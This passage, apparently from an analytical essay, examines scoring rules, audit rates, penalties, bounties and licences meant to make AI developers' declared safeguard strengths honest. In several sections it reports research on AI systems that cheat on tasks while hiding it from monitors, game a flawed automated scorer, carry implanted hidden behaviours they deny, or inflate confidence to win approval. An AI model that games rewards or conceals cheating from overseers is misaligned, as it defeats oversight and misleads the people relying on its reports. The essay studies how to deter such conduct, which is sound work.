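The incentive to lie is much greater under 2*sr* − *r*², the version that rewards strong safeguards more. Honesty then scores 0.09, while the false declarations score 0.9025. In both cases the defender is honest about the area it expects the testers to examine and lies about the others so that the testers choose that area. Overclaiming normally risks a failed test, but here it steers testers away from the overclaimed areas.

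Chen and colleagues give an example from outside security. A company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. An earlier forecast gave solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The company pays an expert for improving on that forecast, but only for the option it picks, since it never learns how the other would have done. The expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. An honest expert earns nothing, because the company picks wind, where the expert had nothing to correct. An expert who claims that wind has no chance sends the company to solar, the worse investment, and expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

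### Giving every area a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty requires every option to keep some chance of selection. Suppose the testers never examine explosives, and two defenders differ only in how likely they think their explosives safeguards are to hold, one putting the chance at 0.30 and the other at 0.90. Any given set of declarations earns both defenders the same expected score, so the same declarations are best for both, and these can't be honest for both. The problem also arises when only some declarations rule out a test of explosives. There are exceptions when a single expert reports, but Chen and colleagues show that they are too rare to be much use in practice.

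A positive chance isn't enough by itself. The testers must also divide each score by the chance that they would pick that area. Suppose the declarations lead them to pick explosives with probability 0.7 and each of the other areas with probability 0.1. They then divide an explosives score by 0.7 and a biology score by 0.1. On average each area contributes

chance × (score / chance) = score,

so the defender expects the same total as if the testers had examined all four areas. Honest declarations earn 3.34 in total, and the false ones above earn 2.75. The defender can still make a biology test more likely, but the payment for that test shrinks in proportion.

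The testers can therefore spend most of their time on the areas the declarations point to. They don't have to announce each area's chance of being tested in advance, as long as the defender trusts that every area has some chance and that the testers will divide by the correct one.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that people often can't commit to choosing a bad option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. That is a serious problem for the energy company, which would sometimes have to build the wrong power plant. It matters less for testers, who can use a random number generator and lose only some time if it sends them to a strong area. They might find a weakness there that the defender didn't know about.

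### The cost in variance

The repair makes scores much noisier. Suppose the testers examine explosives one time in ten and multiply the score by ten when they do. An honest defender gets 5.1 if they examine explosives and the safeguards hold, 9.1 if they examine explosives and the safeguards fail, and nothing from explosives otherwise. The average is still 0.79, but the standard deviation rises from 0.18 to 2.44.

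Much of this noise comes from the fixed 1 in the formula 1 − (*r* − *s*)². The evaluator can award that 1 in every round and multiply only the penalty by ten, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

| Scheme for explosives | Average score | Standard deviation | Rounds until the average is accurate to 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every round | 0.79 | 0.18 | 5 |
| Test one round in ten, multiply the whole score | 0.79 | 2.44 | 930 |
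| Test one round in ten, multiply only the penalty | 0.79 | 0.86 | 115 |

The last column gives the number of rounds after which the standard error of the average falls to 0.08, half the defender's average loss from overclaiming at 0.70. Even the better scheme would need more rounds than most developers will ever go through.

Larger swings also distort the declarations of a defender that dislikes risk. If the evaluator tested one round in ten and made the penalty ten times as large, the risk-averse defender from earlier would declare about 0.62 for biology and 0.46 for explosives, compared with 0.90 and 0.36 when tested every round. The evaluator could restore the earlier declarations by cutting all the stakes to a tenth, but the average loss from lying would also fall to a tenth.

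Hudson proposes competition instead of randomness. Two or more experts each make predictions, and each earns its own score minus the average score of the others. An expert who steers the testers towards an easily predicted area raises everyone's score equally, so it gains nothing. In one version, the testers would go to the area given the lowest probability by any expert. If one expert honestly declared 0.30 for explosives and the other declared 0.96, the testers would go to explosives and the second expert would expect to lose about 0.44 to the first. Hudson proves that the decision maker can then take its preferred option every time.

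The proof assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities, and it would be hard to find a second expert who knows a developer's safeguards that well. Two teams inside the company might know them well enough, but their scores always sum to zero, so the company would gain nothing from accuracy and could still gain from hiding explosives. The second expert would therefore have to be an outsider with very good access.

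### Asking the defender where to look

The evaluator could also ask the defender which area to test. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action to someone who always follows the recommendation. They show that the payment can strictly reward honesty about which action is best and what its expected value is, but not honesty about its other consequences. An expert who was also paid for predicting the details would start to recommend predictable actions. In one of their examples, a quadratic score pays 1 for an action that is certain to end badly, but only 1/*m* on average for the best action, which has *m* equally likely outcomes.

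The schemes that work amount to selling the expert shares in the project. If the project is to find weaknesses, a share could pay 1 when the testers break the recommended area. Suppose the first share costs almost nothing and the price rises steadily as the defender buys more. The defender buys until the price equals its own estimate of the chance of a break, and so reveals that estimate. With *b* = 1 for a break and 0 otherwise, and *r* now standing for the declared chance of a break, one such scheme pays

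2*br* − *r*².

An honest defender expects a score equal to the square of the chance of a break, which is 0.49 for explosives, 0.16 for cyber, 0.04 for chemistry and 0.0025 for biology. It therefore recommends testing explosives and declares a 0.70 chance of a break.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the expert has no other interest in the result, but a defender usually does. If the defender loses *L* from each break and the evaluator multiplies the payment by *c*, the defender prefers recommending explosives to recommending biology only when *c* is above about 1.33*L*. But at that level it would also gain by weakening its explosives safeguards further. Such payments are therefore better suited to confidential tests before release, when a break costs the defender little. A small payment is then enough, and the defender should lose more from a weak safeguard after release than it would gain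 from the payment.

### Overstating to win a release

Now suppose the testers examine every area, but the evaluator allows a release only if the defender declares at least *T* for cyber. Release is worth *V* to the defender. After the test, the defender incurs a penalty of *k*(*r* − *s*)², whether or not the evaluator allowed the release.

A defender with belief *p* below *T* can declare *p* and give up the release, or declare exactly *T* and get it. Overstating adds *k*(*T* − *p*)² to its average penalty, so it overstates when

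*k*(*T* − *p*)² < *V*, or equivalently *T* − *p* < √(*V*/*k*).

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, derive the same condition for AI agents that need approval before they act.

When *T* = 0.8 and the hypothetical defender's belief is 0.60, overstating costs the defender 0.04*k*. If release is worth $10 million, the defender overstates unless *k* is at least $250 million. At *k* = $100 million, every defender with a belief between about 0.48 and 0.80 declares exactly 0.80. Halving the width of this band requires quadrupling *k*.

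A record of test results would expose the lie slowly, because the number of tests needed grows with the inverse square of the overstatement. With a 5% chance of error in either direction, it takes roughly 54 independent tests to distinguish a declared 0.80 from a true 0.60, and about 200 to distinguish it from a true 0.70.

Heavy penalties also fall on honest defenders. At *k* = $250 million, a defender that honestly declares 0.95 pays about $11.9 million on average, which is more than the release is worth, so it would not join a voluntary scheme. The evaluator could pay every participant a fixed sum to offset the penalties, but a defender with no working safeguards could then declare 0, avoid any penalty and collect the same sum.

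### Raising the bar

The overstatement is predictable, so an evaluator can allow for it. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) gives an example in which the evaluator wants to approve everyone with a true chance of success of at least 0.4, and *V*/*k* is 0.09. The evaluator sets the threshold for approval at 0.4 + √0.09 = 0.7. Anyone whose true chance is between 0.4 and 0.7 declares 0.7 and gets approval. Anyone below 0.4 would lose more by declaring 0.7 than approval is worth, so they declare honestly and the evaluator turns them down. The evaluator approves exactly the group it wanted to, even though many of the declarations are false.

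This works only if the raised bar is at most 1, the largest probability anyone can declare. The evaluator therefore needs *V*/*k* to be at most (1 − *T*)², where *T* is now the true standard it wants to enforce. Higher standards are harder to enforce this way because they require a larger *k*. For a standard of 0.80, *k* must be at least 25 times *V*, and for 0.95, at least 400 times *V*, or $4 billion for a release worth $10 million. A logarithmic score always allows a high enough bar because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, but no company can pay an unlimited fine.

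The evaluator also has to know how much the release is worth to the defender. If it wants to require a true belief of at least 0.80 and expects *V*/*k* to be 0.01, it sets the bar for declarations at 0.90. A defender with four times as much to gain will then clear the bar with a true belief of only 0.70. Customers or insurers who treat a declaration of 0.90 as the defender's true belief would also be misled.

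Lovén and Tarkoma's analysis suggests an alternative in which the benefit rises in proportion to the declared confidence. For example, each extra 0.01 of declared confidence might let the developer offer the model to another 1% of its customers. With *V* at $10 million and *k* at $100 million, every defender would overstate its confidence by *V*/(2*k*) = 0.05, unless that would put the declaration above 1. The evaluator could subtract 0.05 and recover nearly every defender's true belief. But defenders with weak safeguards would still get a partial release, and Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no proportional rule can approve exactly the right group.

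### Compensation rules

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier cancels out the expert's interest in the decision more directly. The decision maker pays a proper score and subtracts whatever the expert gains from the decision. In the release example, the evaluator would charge $10 million for permission to release. This would cancel the $10 million the defender gains by overstating, and overstating would still increase its average penalty, so it would declare honestly. Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form. The deduction may have to depend on the outcome too, since a release is probably worth less to the defender if its safeguards then fail.

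A company has little reason to apply if the fee equals the full value of a release. Boutilier therefore also asks what would make an expert willing to take part, whatever decision they expect if they stay silent. In this example, the evaluator would have to drop the fee and pay $10 million to every defender it turned down. A regulator seems unlikely to pay companies because their safeguards are weak. Boutilier notes that such payments are unnecessary if the decision maker can force the expert to report, as a regulator with the right legal powers could.

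The evaluator must also know *V*, and small errors matter. Suppose release is worth $10 million, *k* is $100 million and the threshold is 0.80:

| Fee for release | Who misreports |
|---|---|
| None | Beliefs from about 0.48 to 0.80 overstate |
| $9 million | Beliefs from 0.70 to 0.80 overstate |
| $10 million | Nobody |
| $11 million | Beliefs from 0.80 to 0.90 understate, to avoid the fee |

An approximate fee is therefore much better than none, and Boutilier proves general limits on how far an expert will misreport when the decision maker knows the expert's interests only roughly. In Boutilier's example, a strategy chief asks a division head to forecast demand for a product, and would normally have some idea of what the division head stands to gain. A regulator would know much less about the value of an AI launch. That value might depend on a rival's release date or on contracts the regulator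 has never seen, and the company would have a reason to understate it, since doing so would reduce the fee.

### Does the credibility trilemma apply to developers?

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* is about an AI agent that states its confidence before acting and may act alone only if that confidence clears a threshold. Lovén and colleagues prove that if some of the most useful actions have a chance of success below the threshold, the agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence honestly and get approval. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest report on one of those actions would be below the threshold. The agent can achieve any two of these goals if it gives up approval by asking a human when it is unsure, honesty by inflating its confidence, or usefulness by choosing a safer action.

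Lovén and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, with 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They sampled up to 32 answers to each question and calculated the model's confidence in each from the probabilities it had assigned to its own words. A program then picked the answer that scored best on accurate confidence plus a bonus for clearing the threshold. The largest bonus raised the average squared error of the chosen confidence levels by 41% compared with no bonus. With a threshold of 0.7, on questions where the model was usually less reliable than that, 66% of the selected answers had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. The main results held for two other small models.

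The experiment provides little evidence about how developers behave. A program chose among the models' answers using a formula that rewarded high confidence, so some inflation was to be expected even though the models didn't decide to overclaim.

The theory carries over better because it depends on incentives, not on the kind of agent responding to them. Like the agent, a developer has private knowledge and wants approval, and one of Lovén and Tarkoma's examples is a regulator that authorises a self-reported risk assessment. A developer whose safeguards fall short of a release threshold can admit this and wait, overclaim, or release a more restricted model, which are much the same options the agent has.

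A developer can also improve its safeguards until an honest declaration meets the threshold. The agent in the model can't do this, because the theory treats the chance of success as fixed once the agent has chosen an action. A threshold can be useful because it encourages such improvements, at least when overclaiming would leave the developer worse off than making them.

Other assumptions fit developers less well. The agent knows its exact chance of success, but a developer can be honestly wrong about its safeguards. The raised bar also relies on everyone having the same amount to gain from approval, while AI companies have different amounts to gain.

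The theory also assumes that someone scores each declaration against the result, but none of the AI evaluation schemes described earlier does this. Without a score, *k* is zero and the formula puts no limit on overstatement. Legal liability and damage to a company's reputation may discourage false claims in a similar way, but nobody has measured what value of *k* they correspond to.

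## How many checks keep declarations honest?

An evaluator doesn't have to test every declaration to discourage false ones. Overclaiming stops paying once

audit probability × detection chance × penalty > gain from the false declaration.

The audit probability is the chance that an independent test checks a given declaration, and the detection chance is how often such a test exposes a false one. Suppose overclaiming on explosives is worth $10 million to the hypothetical defender. If the evaluator checks one declaration in five and a check exposes half of the false ones, the penalty has to exceed $100 million to deter overclaiming. If a defender who is exposed also loses the original $10 million, the additional penalty only has to exceed $90 million.

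This reasoning goes back to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, which treated crime as a calculation of expected gains and losses. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to training AI models, in a setup where one model answers questions and another decides which answers to audit.

### Rare heavy penalties or frequent light ones

This condition depends only on the audit rate multiplied by the fine, so a 2% rate with a fine of 50 should deter as well as a 20% rate with a fine of 5. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this on a small language model. They trained it against a flawed automated scorer, whose marks it could raise without improving its answers. In a random audit, a better scorer's mark replaced the original, and the model was fined if the original mark had been much too high.

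AI judges then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training. They preferred the trained model's answers 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with the 2% audit rate and 71.4% with the 20% rate. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the training process, in which a few heavily penalized answers dominated each update. The result may not apply to companies, which can read the schedule of fines and calculate the expected fine. But rare, heavy fines have other problems, because a firm can't pay more than it has and a regulator may hesitate to impose a ruinous fine.

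In the same experiment, fixed-trigger audits checked an answer whenever two flawed scorers disagreed by more than a set amount. About 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the trigger, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The difference could be due to chance, but an evaluator that checks only declarations above 0.90 would probably receive many declarations just below that, such as 0.89.

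### When a check reveals the truth

No red team can measure a safeguard's exact strength, but imagining a check that could shows how few checks might be enough at best. For this case, Meir and colleagues propose a scheme in which the evaluator picks a cut-off *c* and cannot give a grade below −*x*.

- A defender that declares *c* or less gets the grade *c* without a check.
- The evaluator checks a higher declaration *t* with probability (*t* − *c*)/(*t* + *x*). The defender gets *t*, unless a check contradicts the declaration, in which case it gets −*x*.

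With a cut-off of 0.5, the evaluator checks a declaration of 0.9 with probability 44% if *x* is 0, 21% if *x* is 1 and 8% if *x* is 4.

If *a* is the chance of a check, a false declaration of *t* earns (1 − *a*)*t* − *ax* on average, which equals *t* − *a*(*t* + *x*). The formula for *a* makes this equal to *c*, whatever the defender declares. An honest defender gets its true strength or *c*, whichever is higher, so it never does worse than one that lies.

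For the hypothetical defender and a cut-off of 0.5, the scheme gives:

| Area | True strength | Grade for honesty | Chance of a check, *x* = 0 | *x* = 1 | *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.95 | 0.95 | 47% | 23% | 9% |
| Chemistry | 0.80 | 0.80 | 38% | 17% | 6% |
| Cyber | 0.60 | 0.60 | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| Explosives | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The evaluator checks about one area per evaluation when *x* is 0, and about one area in every six evaluations when *x* is 4.

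Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme can beat this family if honesty must always be a best strategy, honest defenders must never be graded below their true strength, and no grade may fall below −*x*. For any scheme that meets these requirements, some cut-off in the family needs no more checks than that scheme and overgrades defenders by no more, whatever the mix of strong and weak defenders.

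The drawback is that weak defenders get grades that are too high. The explosives safeguards get 0.50 instead of 0.30, because the defender could expect 0.50 from lying and an honest declaration has to get at least that much. A lower cut-off reduces this overgrading but requires more checks. If strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and *x* is 0, a cut-off of 0.5 requires checking 15% of declarations and overgrades by 0.125 on average. A cut-off of 0.2 reduces the average overgrading to 0.02 but requires checking 48%.

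The evaluator knows that a grade of 0.50 means "0.50 or less", so the high grade doesn't deceive it. But the defender still receives whatever benefits come with a 0.50, and it gains nothing by improving its explosives safeguards from 0.30 to 0.45.

### When everyone might lie at once

Under this scheme, a weak defender expects 0.50 whether or not it lies, so it has no reason to prefer honesty. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies audits of people who claim benefits or loans. It assumes that when several outcomes are possible, the worst one for the auditor happens.

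In one example, a weak claimant gets 1 for honesty and 2 for claiming to be strong, but loses 4 if an audit exposes the lie. Lying therefore earns 2 − 4*a* on average, where *a* is the audit rate, so the critical rate is 25%. Weak claimants all lie below that rate and are all honest above it. At exactly 25%, any mixture is possible, and the auditor's worst-case benefit is 0.25, compared with nearly 1.88 at a slightly higher rate. An evaluator should therefore check slightly more often than the critical rate. A larger penalty can replace some of the checks, since doubling it to 8 halves the critical rate to 12.5%.

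A fixed budget creates another problem. Suppose 100 defenders face these payoffs, half of them are strong, and the evaluator can make 20 checks, all on defenders that claim to be strong. If the weak defenders are honest, there are 50 such claims, each with a 40% chance of being checked, and a weak defender would do worse by lying. If all 100 claim to be strong, the chance falls to 20%, and weak defenders do better by lying. Either situation can persist. Das and colleagues show that the evaluator needs more than 25 checks here to rule out the dishonest one.

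### When an honest defender can fail

A real test returns a pass or a fail. An honest defender can fail it, and the cut-off scheme would then punish that defender as a liar.

Defenders gain by overstating their probabilities if the evaluator applies the rule 2*sr* − *r*² only to the areas it checks and gives the others their declared value. Here *r* is the declared probability, and *s* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the evaluator checks half of all declarations at random, a defender does best by adding 0.50 to every probability, up to a maximum of 1. Meir and colleagues prove that if unchecked defenders get their declared value plus a constant, honesty is optimal only when everyone is checked.

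Their linear scheme adjusts both grades instead. The evaluator checks a declaration of *r* with probability *r*. The defender gets ¼ + *r* without a check and 2*s* − ¾ with one. If it privately believes that its safeguards will hold with probability *p*, its expected grade is

*r*(2*p* − ¾) + (1 − *r*)(¼ + *r*) = ¼ + 2*rp* − *r*².

This is the earlier proper scoring rule plus a quarter of a point, so honesty is still optimal even though the evaluator skips some checks. Declaring 0.70 for explosives instead of 0.30 still loses 0.16 points on average.

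Honest defenders get ¼ + *p*² on average, which exceeds their true strength by (*p* − ½)². The excess is never more than 0.25, and for explosives it is only 0.04. The main drawback is the number of checks. An honest declaration from the hypothetical defender triggers an average of 2.65 checks across the four areas. The cut-off scheme would need only about 1.07 if checks were perfect and it had the same largest penalty (0.75) and the same limit on overgrading (0.25). Nobody has shown that the linear scheme is the best available for noisy tests, so some of this gap might be avoidable.

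Larger penalties again allow fewer checks, but they can greatly lower an honest defender's grade. In a variant that checks half as often, the lowest grade falls from −0.75 to −3.75. A defender that honestly declares 0.95 for biology would receive this grade about 2.4% of the time.

### What a red team can detect

A jailbreak proves that a safeguard has a hole, but a red team that finds no jailbreak may have missed a hole. Suppose the defender knows of a hole and declares that there isn't one. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts finds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

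| Attempts per audit | Detection chance | Penalty needed at a 20% audit rate, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 12.2 |
| 10 | 65% | 7.7 |
| 20 | 88% | 5.7 |
| 40 | 99% | 5.1 |

If only a fifth of declarations are checked, the necessary penalty can't fall below five times the gain, however many attempts each check includes. The evaluator would do better to replace 20 attempts on a fifth of declarations with four on every declaration, which takes the same number of attempts in total. Four attempts have only a 34% chance of finding the hole, but the necessary penalty falls to 2.9 times the gain. This assumes that starting an audit costs nothing and that attempts don't build on one another. The second assumption fails for a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to develop, which one-hour audits would miss no matter how many were run.

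Attempts are also rarely independent, since members of a red team tend to know the same techniques. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, gives a formula for AI monitors that share a blind spot, and the same mathematics fits red-team attempts. If a share *ρ* of holes is beyond every attempt, and each attempt finds a hole with overall probability *d*, then *m* attempts find it with probability

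(1 − *ρ*)[1 − (1 − *d*/(1 − *ρ*))^*m*].

With *d* at 0.1 and half of all holes in the blind spot, 20 attempts detect 49% of all holes, and the penalty must exceed 10.1 times the gain. If the blind spot covers 80% of holes, detection falls to 20% and the penalty must exceed 25 times the gain. A thousand more attempts would hardly change either result, but one attacker with a different method might. The true figures could be worse, because a defender that knows the usual attacks can choose to lie only about holes those attacks miss.

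To set a penalty, the evaluator needs to estimate the detection chance, which it can do by planting known weaknesses and counting how many the red team finds. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to compare auditing tools, testing them on 56 language models, each with an implanted hidden behaviour that it doesn't disclose when asked. If a red team found 18 of 20 planted weaknesses, the 95% confidence interval for its detection chance would run from about 68% to 99%. At a 20% audit rate, the necessary penalty would be between 5.1 and 7.3 times the gain, provided that planted weaknesses are as hard to find as real ones.

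### Penalties that hit honest defenders

A successful attack doesn't prove that the defender lied, because a defender that honestly declares 0.95 still fails one test in 20. With a 20% audit rate and a penalty of 5.7 times the gain, this honest defender loses about 6% of the gain on average, which seems tolerable.

The larger risk is that a defender suffers for a failed test even after admitting the weakness, for example because newspapers report the jailbreak the same way whether or not the defender admitted it. Admitting the weakness then protects the defender less, so the penalty for lying has to rise to make up for it.

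Hochberg's model shows how large this effect can be, although it concerns AI systems in training, not companies. An AI that faces an unsolvable task can give up or cheat, and a monitor catches concealed cheating 10% of the time. In the main example, concealed cheating still earns 87% of the normal reward on average, so the fine must exceed 0.87/0.10 = 8.7 times the reward to deter it. If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest behaviour, the fine must exceed 0.87/(0.10 − 0.05) = 17.4 times the reward. If it flags honest behaviour as often as concealed cheating, no fine is large enough to deter cheating.

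Fines also make concealment more attractive relative to open cheating, because the monitor catches open cheating far more often. Heavy penalties for overclaiming could similarly push developers towards strategic underexposure, which involves no false statement that a check could catch.

### Paying for admissions of weakness

Hochberg also considers rewarding a model for reporting that it can't solve a task. On unsolvable tasks, this reward has to exceed what concealed cheating earns, which in the example is at least 87% of the reward for solving the task. The trainer also has to check some of the reports, since a model could otherwise call a hard but solvable task impossible and skip the work. If a report earns as much as solving the task, checking slightly more than 5% of reports is enough, provided the model knows which tasks it can solve.

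The timing of rewards and penalties made a large difference in the simulations. When a single network handled both kinds of task and the reward for reporting arrived together with the penalty, the network was still cheating in secret at the end of 50 of 100 runs. When the reward came first, 98 of 100 runs ended with honest reports, because concealed cheating had less chance to become a habit. Companies don't learn by the same process, but a regulator could still offer credit for admissions before it starts issuing fines.

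The cut-off grade of Meir and colleagues also rewards admitting weakness, by just enough to match the gain from lying. But if an admission earned money or a lighter inspection, a company might leave a safeguard unrepaired to keep the benefit. The evaluator could limit this by rewarding the admission of each weakness only once and requiring a repair by a set date.

### Will the evaluator keep checking?

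All these schemes assume that the evaluator carries out the checks it has announced. If the threat of checks keeps everyone honest, each check costs money and finds no lies. Agarwal and colleagues show that in their model an auditor then prefers to stop checking, which makes lying profitable again.

The only balance in their model has both sides acting partly at random. The share of honest behaviour is

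(value of a catch − cost of an audit) / (value of a catch + cost of a false alarm).

If a catch adds 10 to the auditor's payoff, an audit subtracts 2 and false alarms subtract nothing, 80% of declarations are honest. Harsher penalties for lying don't change this share, because the auditor responds by checking less often. Agarwal and colleagues add that this balance is generally unstable when both sides are learning, so their method keeps adjusting the rewards during training.

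The auditor's funding can make the problem worse. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) analyses checks on whether AI operators comply with requests to remove data from their models. Its auditor maximises income from fines minus audit costs, so it has no financial reason to check an honest company. An evaluator with a fixed budget could instead commit to a set number of checks each year and choose which declarations to check by public lottery.

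### A handful of developers

Much of this theory was developed for large populations, such as students, taxpayers and benefit claimants. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so several of the theory's assumptions fail.

The cut-off scheme keeps a single defender honest, but choosing a cut-off that limits average overgrading requires knowing how strong defenders usually are. Meir and colleagues show how to estimate this from the other participants' declarations, with an extra error of at most 1/*n* for *n* participants. This bound is 0.001 for 1,000 students but 0.2 for five developers. Counting each developer's four areas as separate participants wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer could use its declaration in one area to influence its own cut-off in another.

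Das and colleagues assume so many claimants that no single one affects the audit rate, and they leave small groups and noisy checks to future work. An example with the same payoffs has two strong developers, three weak ones and a single check. If one weak developer lies, three developers claim to be strong, and the liar's 33% chance of being checked is enough to deter it. If all three weak developers lie, each faces only a 20% chance, and lying becomes the better choice. Three companies that meet regularly could coordinate their lies much more easily than thousands of strangers could.

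Low audit rates also mean very few checks. Five developers with four areas and two releases a year make 40 declarations. At an 8% audit rate, the evaluator carries out about three checks a year, and each developer has an even chance of getting through the year without one. The penalties needed to keep declarations honest at such low rates may not be credible. If a release is worth $1 billion, a penalty of 5.7 times the gain is $5.7 billion, and a government that relies on the company's models might well decide not to collect it.

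The industry is small enough that every declaration could feasibly be checked. Checking five developers in four areas takes 20 tests per round of releases, and FAR.AI covered four companies' models in five areas within two months. If each test has an 88% chance of exposing a false declaration, checking all of them reduces the penalty needed to deter lying from 5.7 times the gain to about 1.14 times.

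## Can bonds, bounties and licence terms make declared confidence believable?

A government might hesitate to collect a multibillion-dollar penalty from a company after a failed test. It could instead have the company accept the risk before the test by choosing among contracts whose value depends on the result. The choice serves as a declaration of confidence, and a company that overstates its confidence expects to lose money.

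### A cautious contract and a bold one

Suppose the evaluator offers the hypothetical defender two contracts for each area. The cautious contract pays 1 whatever happens. The bold one pays 3 if the safeguards hold and costs 6 if they fail. A defender that believes they will hold with probability *p* expects the bold contract to earn

3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 6,

which is more than 1 only if *p* exceeds 7/9, or about 0.78.

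| Area | Private belief | Expected value of the bold contract | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.95 | 2.55 | Bold |
| Chemistry | 0.80 | 1.20 | Bold |
| Cyber | 0.60 | −0.60 | Cautious |
| Explosives | 0.30 | −3.30 | Cautious |

Anyone who knows the terms can tell from the defender's choices which safeguards it rates above 0.78, even though it never states a number. Offering more contracts reveals its beliefs more precisely. If the evaluator adds one that pays 2 if the safeguard holds and charges 1 if it fails, that contract is best for beliefs between 2/3 and 5/6, so the defender switches to it for chemistry but not for biology. With a separate contract for every possible belief, the menu becomes a strictly proper scoring rule.

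The cautious contract pays even a defender with no working safeguards. The evaluator can avoid this by subtracting 1 from every payment. Choosing the cautious contract is then the same as not taking part, and the bold contract becomes a bond. The defender deposits 7, loses it if the safeguards fail, and gets it back with 2 more if they hold. The confidence threshold for choosing the bold contract is still 7/9.

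### From warranties to bounties

Economists first worked out this idea for consumer products. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that a guarantee can signal reliability because it costs the maker of a reliable product less, and Grossman's 1981 paper on disclosure also deals with warranties. Suppose a developer promises customers 100 if its safeguards fail. On average, the promise costs 5 for biology safeguards and 70 for explosives safeguards. If customers will pay 25 more for the warranty, only developers whose confidence in their safeguards is above 0.75 gain by offering it.

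Warranties suit safeguards against misuse less well. Most victims of a misused model aren't its customers, so customers may not pay much extra for a warranty. A customer could also collect on a warranty by jailbreaking the model, which is what a bounty pays people to do.

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposes measuring software security by the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a vulnerability. A company can put a lower bound on this cost for its own product by paying a fixed reward for every new vulnerability and fixing each one until the reports stop. It can put an upper bound on the cost for a rival's product by buying one vulnerability in it. If its own lower bound is above the rival's upper bound, the company has evidence that its product is more secure.

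The rival doesn't have to agree to any of this. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak already allow a similar comparison between AI models.

The size of a prize can also show what the developer believes. Suppose the hypothetical defender gains $10,000 in goodwill from offering a prize, and expects to pay it out with probability 1 − *p*. It would then offer at most $10,000/(1 − *p*), which is $200,000 for biology, $50,000 for chemistry, $25,000 for cyber and about $14,300 for explosives. But an outsider can't infer *p* from the prize without knowing what the goodwill is worth. If it is worth $1 million, the defender could profitably offer a $1 million prize for explosives while expecting someone to claim it. A larger prize also attracts better attackers, so *p* falls as the prize rises.

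### What an unclaimed prize shows

Schechter's lower bound assumes that anyone who can find a break for less than the reward will do so and report it. Suppose instead that an outsider sees a 0.30 chance that the explosives safeguards have no hole. If there is a hole, the outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that someone able to find it was allowed to enter, a 70% chance that this person then tried hard enough, and a 90% chance that they claimed the prize instead of using or selling what they found. Together these give about a 50% chance of a claim. An unclaimed prize therefore raises the outsider's estimate from 0.30 to

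0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.46.

Even if all three chances were 95%, the estimate would rise only to 0.75.

In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) examines how such a market could go wrong. Testers have to spend time learning a product before they find anything, so a short or uncertain programme discourages them. Ozment suggests that the company commit to a minimum duration or a minimum total payout, and that a trusted third party hold the money.

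The value of a break elsewhere is harder to deal with. Some testers won't report a flaw because of it, and those who do may be tempted to sell the same flaw before the company fixes it. Ozment would withhold part of the reward if attacks appear before the fix, but this deters only testers who would lose more than they would earn from the sale. With jailbreaks, some of the people an evaluator worries about most want to cause harm and may not care about the money.

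Both sides can also cheat. An employee could plant a flaw for an outside partner to report. The company could use a front person to report a flaw it already knew about, which would bring down a rising reward. It could also refuse to pay by claiming a report was a duplicate. Ozment thinks concern for its reputation would deter a company from much of this, and a third party that checks the reports would help settle disputes over duplicates.

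A bounty can make an honest company look bad. In Ozment's invented example, a company runs a bounty, pays for four vulnerabilities and fixes them. A competitor without a bounty then advertises that nobody has found any vulnerabilities in its own product, and the first company's sales collapse. This is another case of strategic underexposure. Schechter proposes that the first company buy a vulnerability in the competitor's product and have a third party confirm the purchase.

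### A licence that pays off only for strong safeguards

A regulator could build the same kind of choice into permission to sell. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that studied Chatbot Arena) describes a scheme in which providers that choose to enter pay a fee and pick a licence from a menu. Each licence limits what the provider may charge, depending on the test evidence. The regulator wants each compliant provider to have at least one licence worth more to it than the fee, and non-compliant providers to have none.

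A single licence is enough when there is one area and one test. Suppose the regulator requires safeguards to have more than a 0.65 chance of holding. It charges $65 million for a licence that is worth $100 million if the safeguards hold and nothing if they fail. If *p* is the chance that they hold, the licence is worth $100 million × *p* on average, so only providers that believe *p* is above 0.65 expect to gain by buying it. The hypothetical defender would buy it for biology and chemistry.

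An ordinary pass-or-fail test can attract bad systems or deter good ones if the regulator ignores these incentives. Suppose the fee is $15 million and a pass is worth $100 million. A provider whose bad system has a 20% chance of passing expects to gain $20 million before the fee, so it applies. A stricter test could deter that provider, but if good systems then pass less than 15% of the time, their providers won't apply either.

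Singh and colleagues also describe a licence that grows with repeated tests. It starts out worth the fee, and the provider chooses a stake *λ* of zero or more before each test. For a required chance of 0.65, the regulator multiplies the licence's value by

1 + *λ*(*s* − 0.65),

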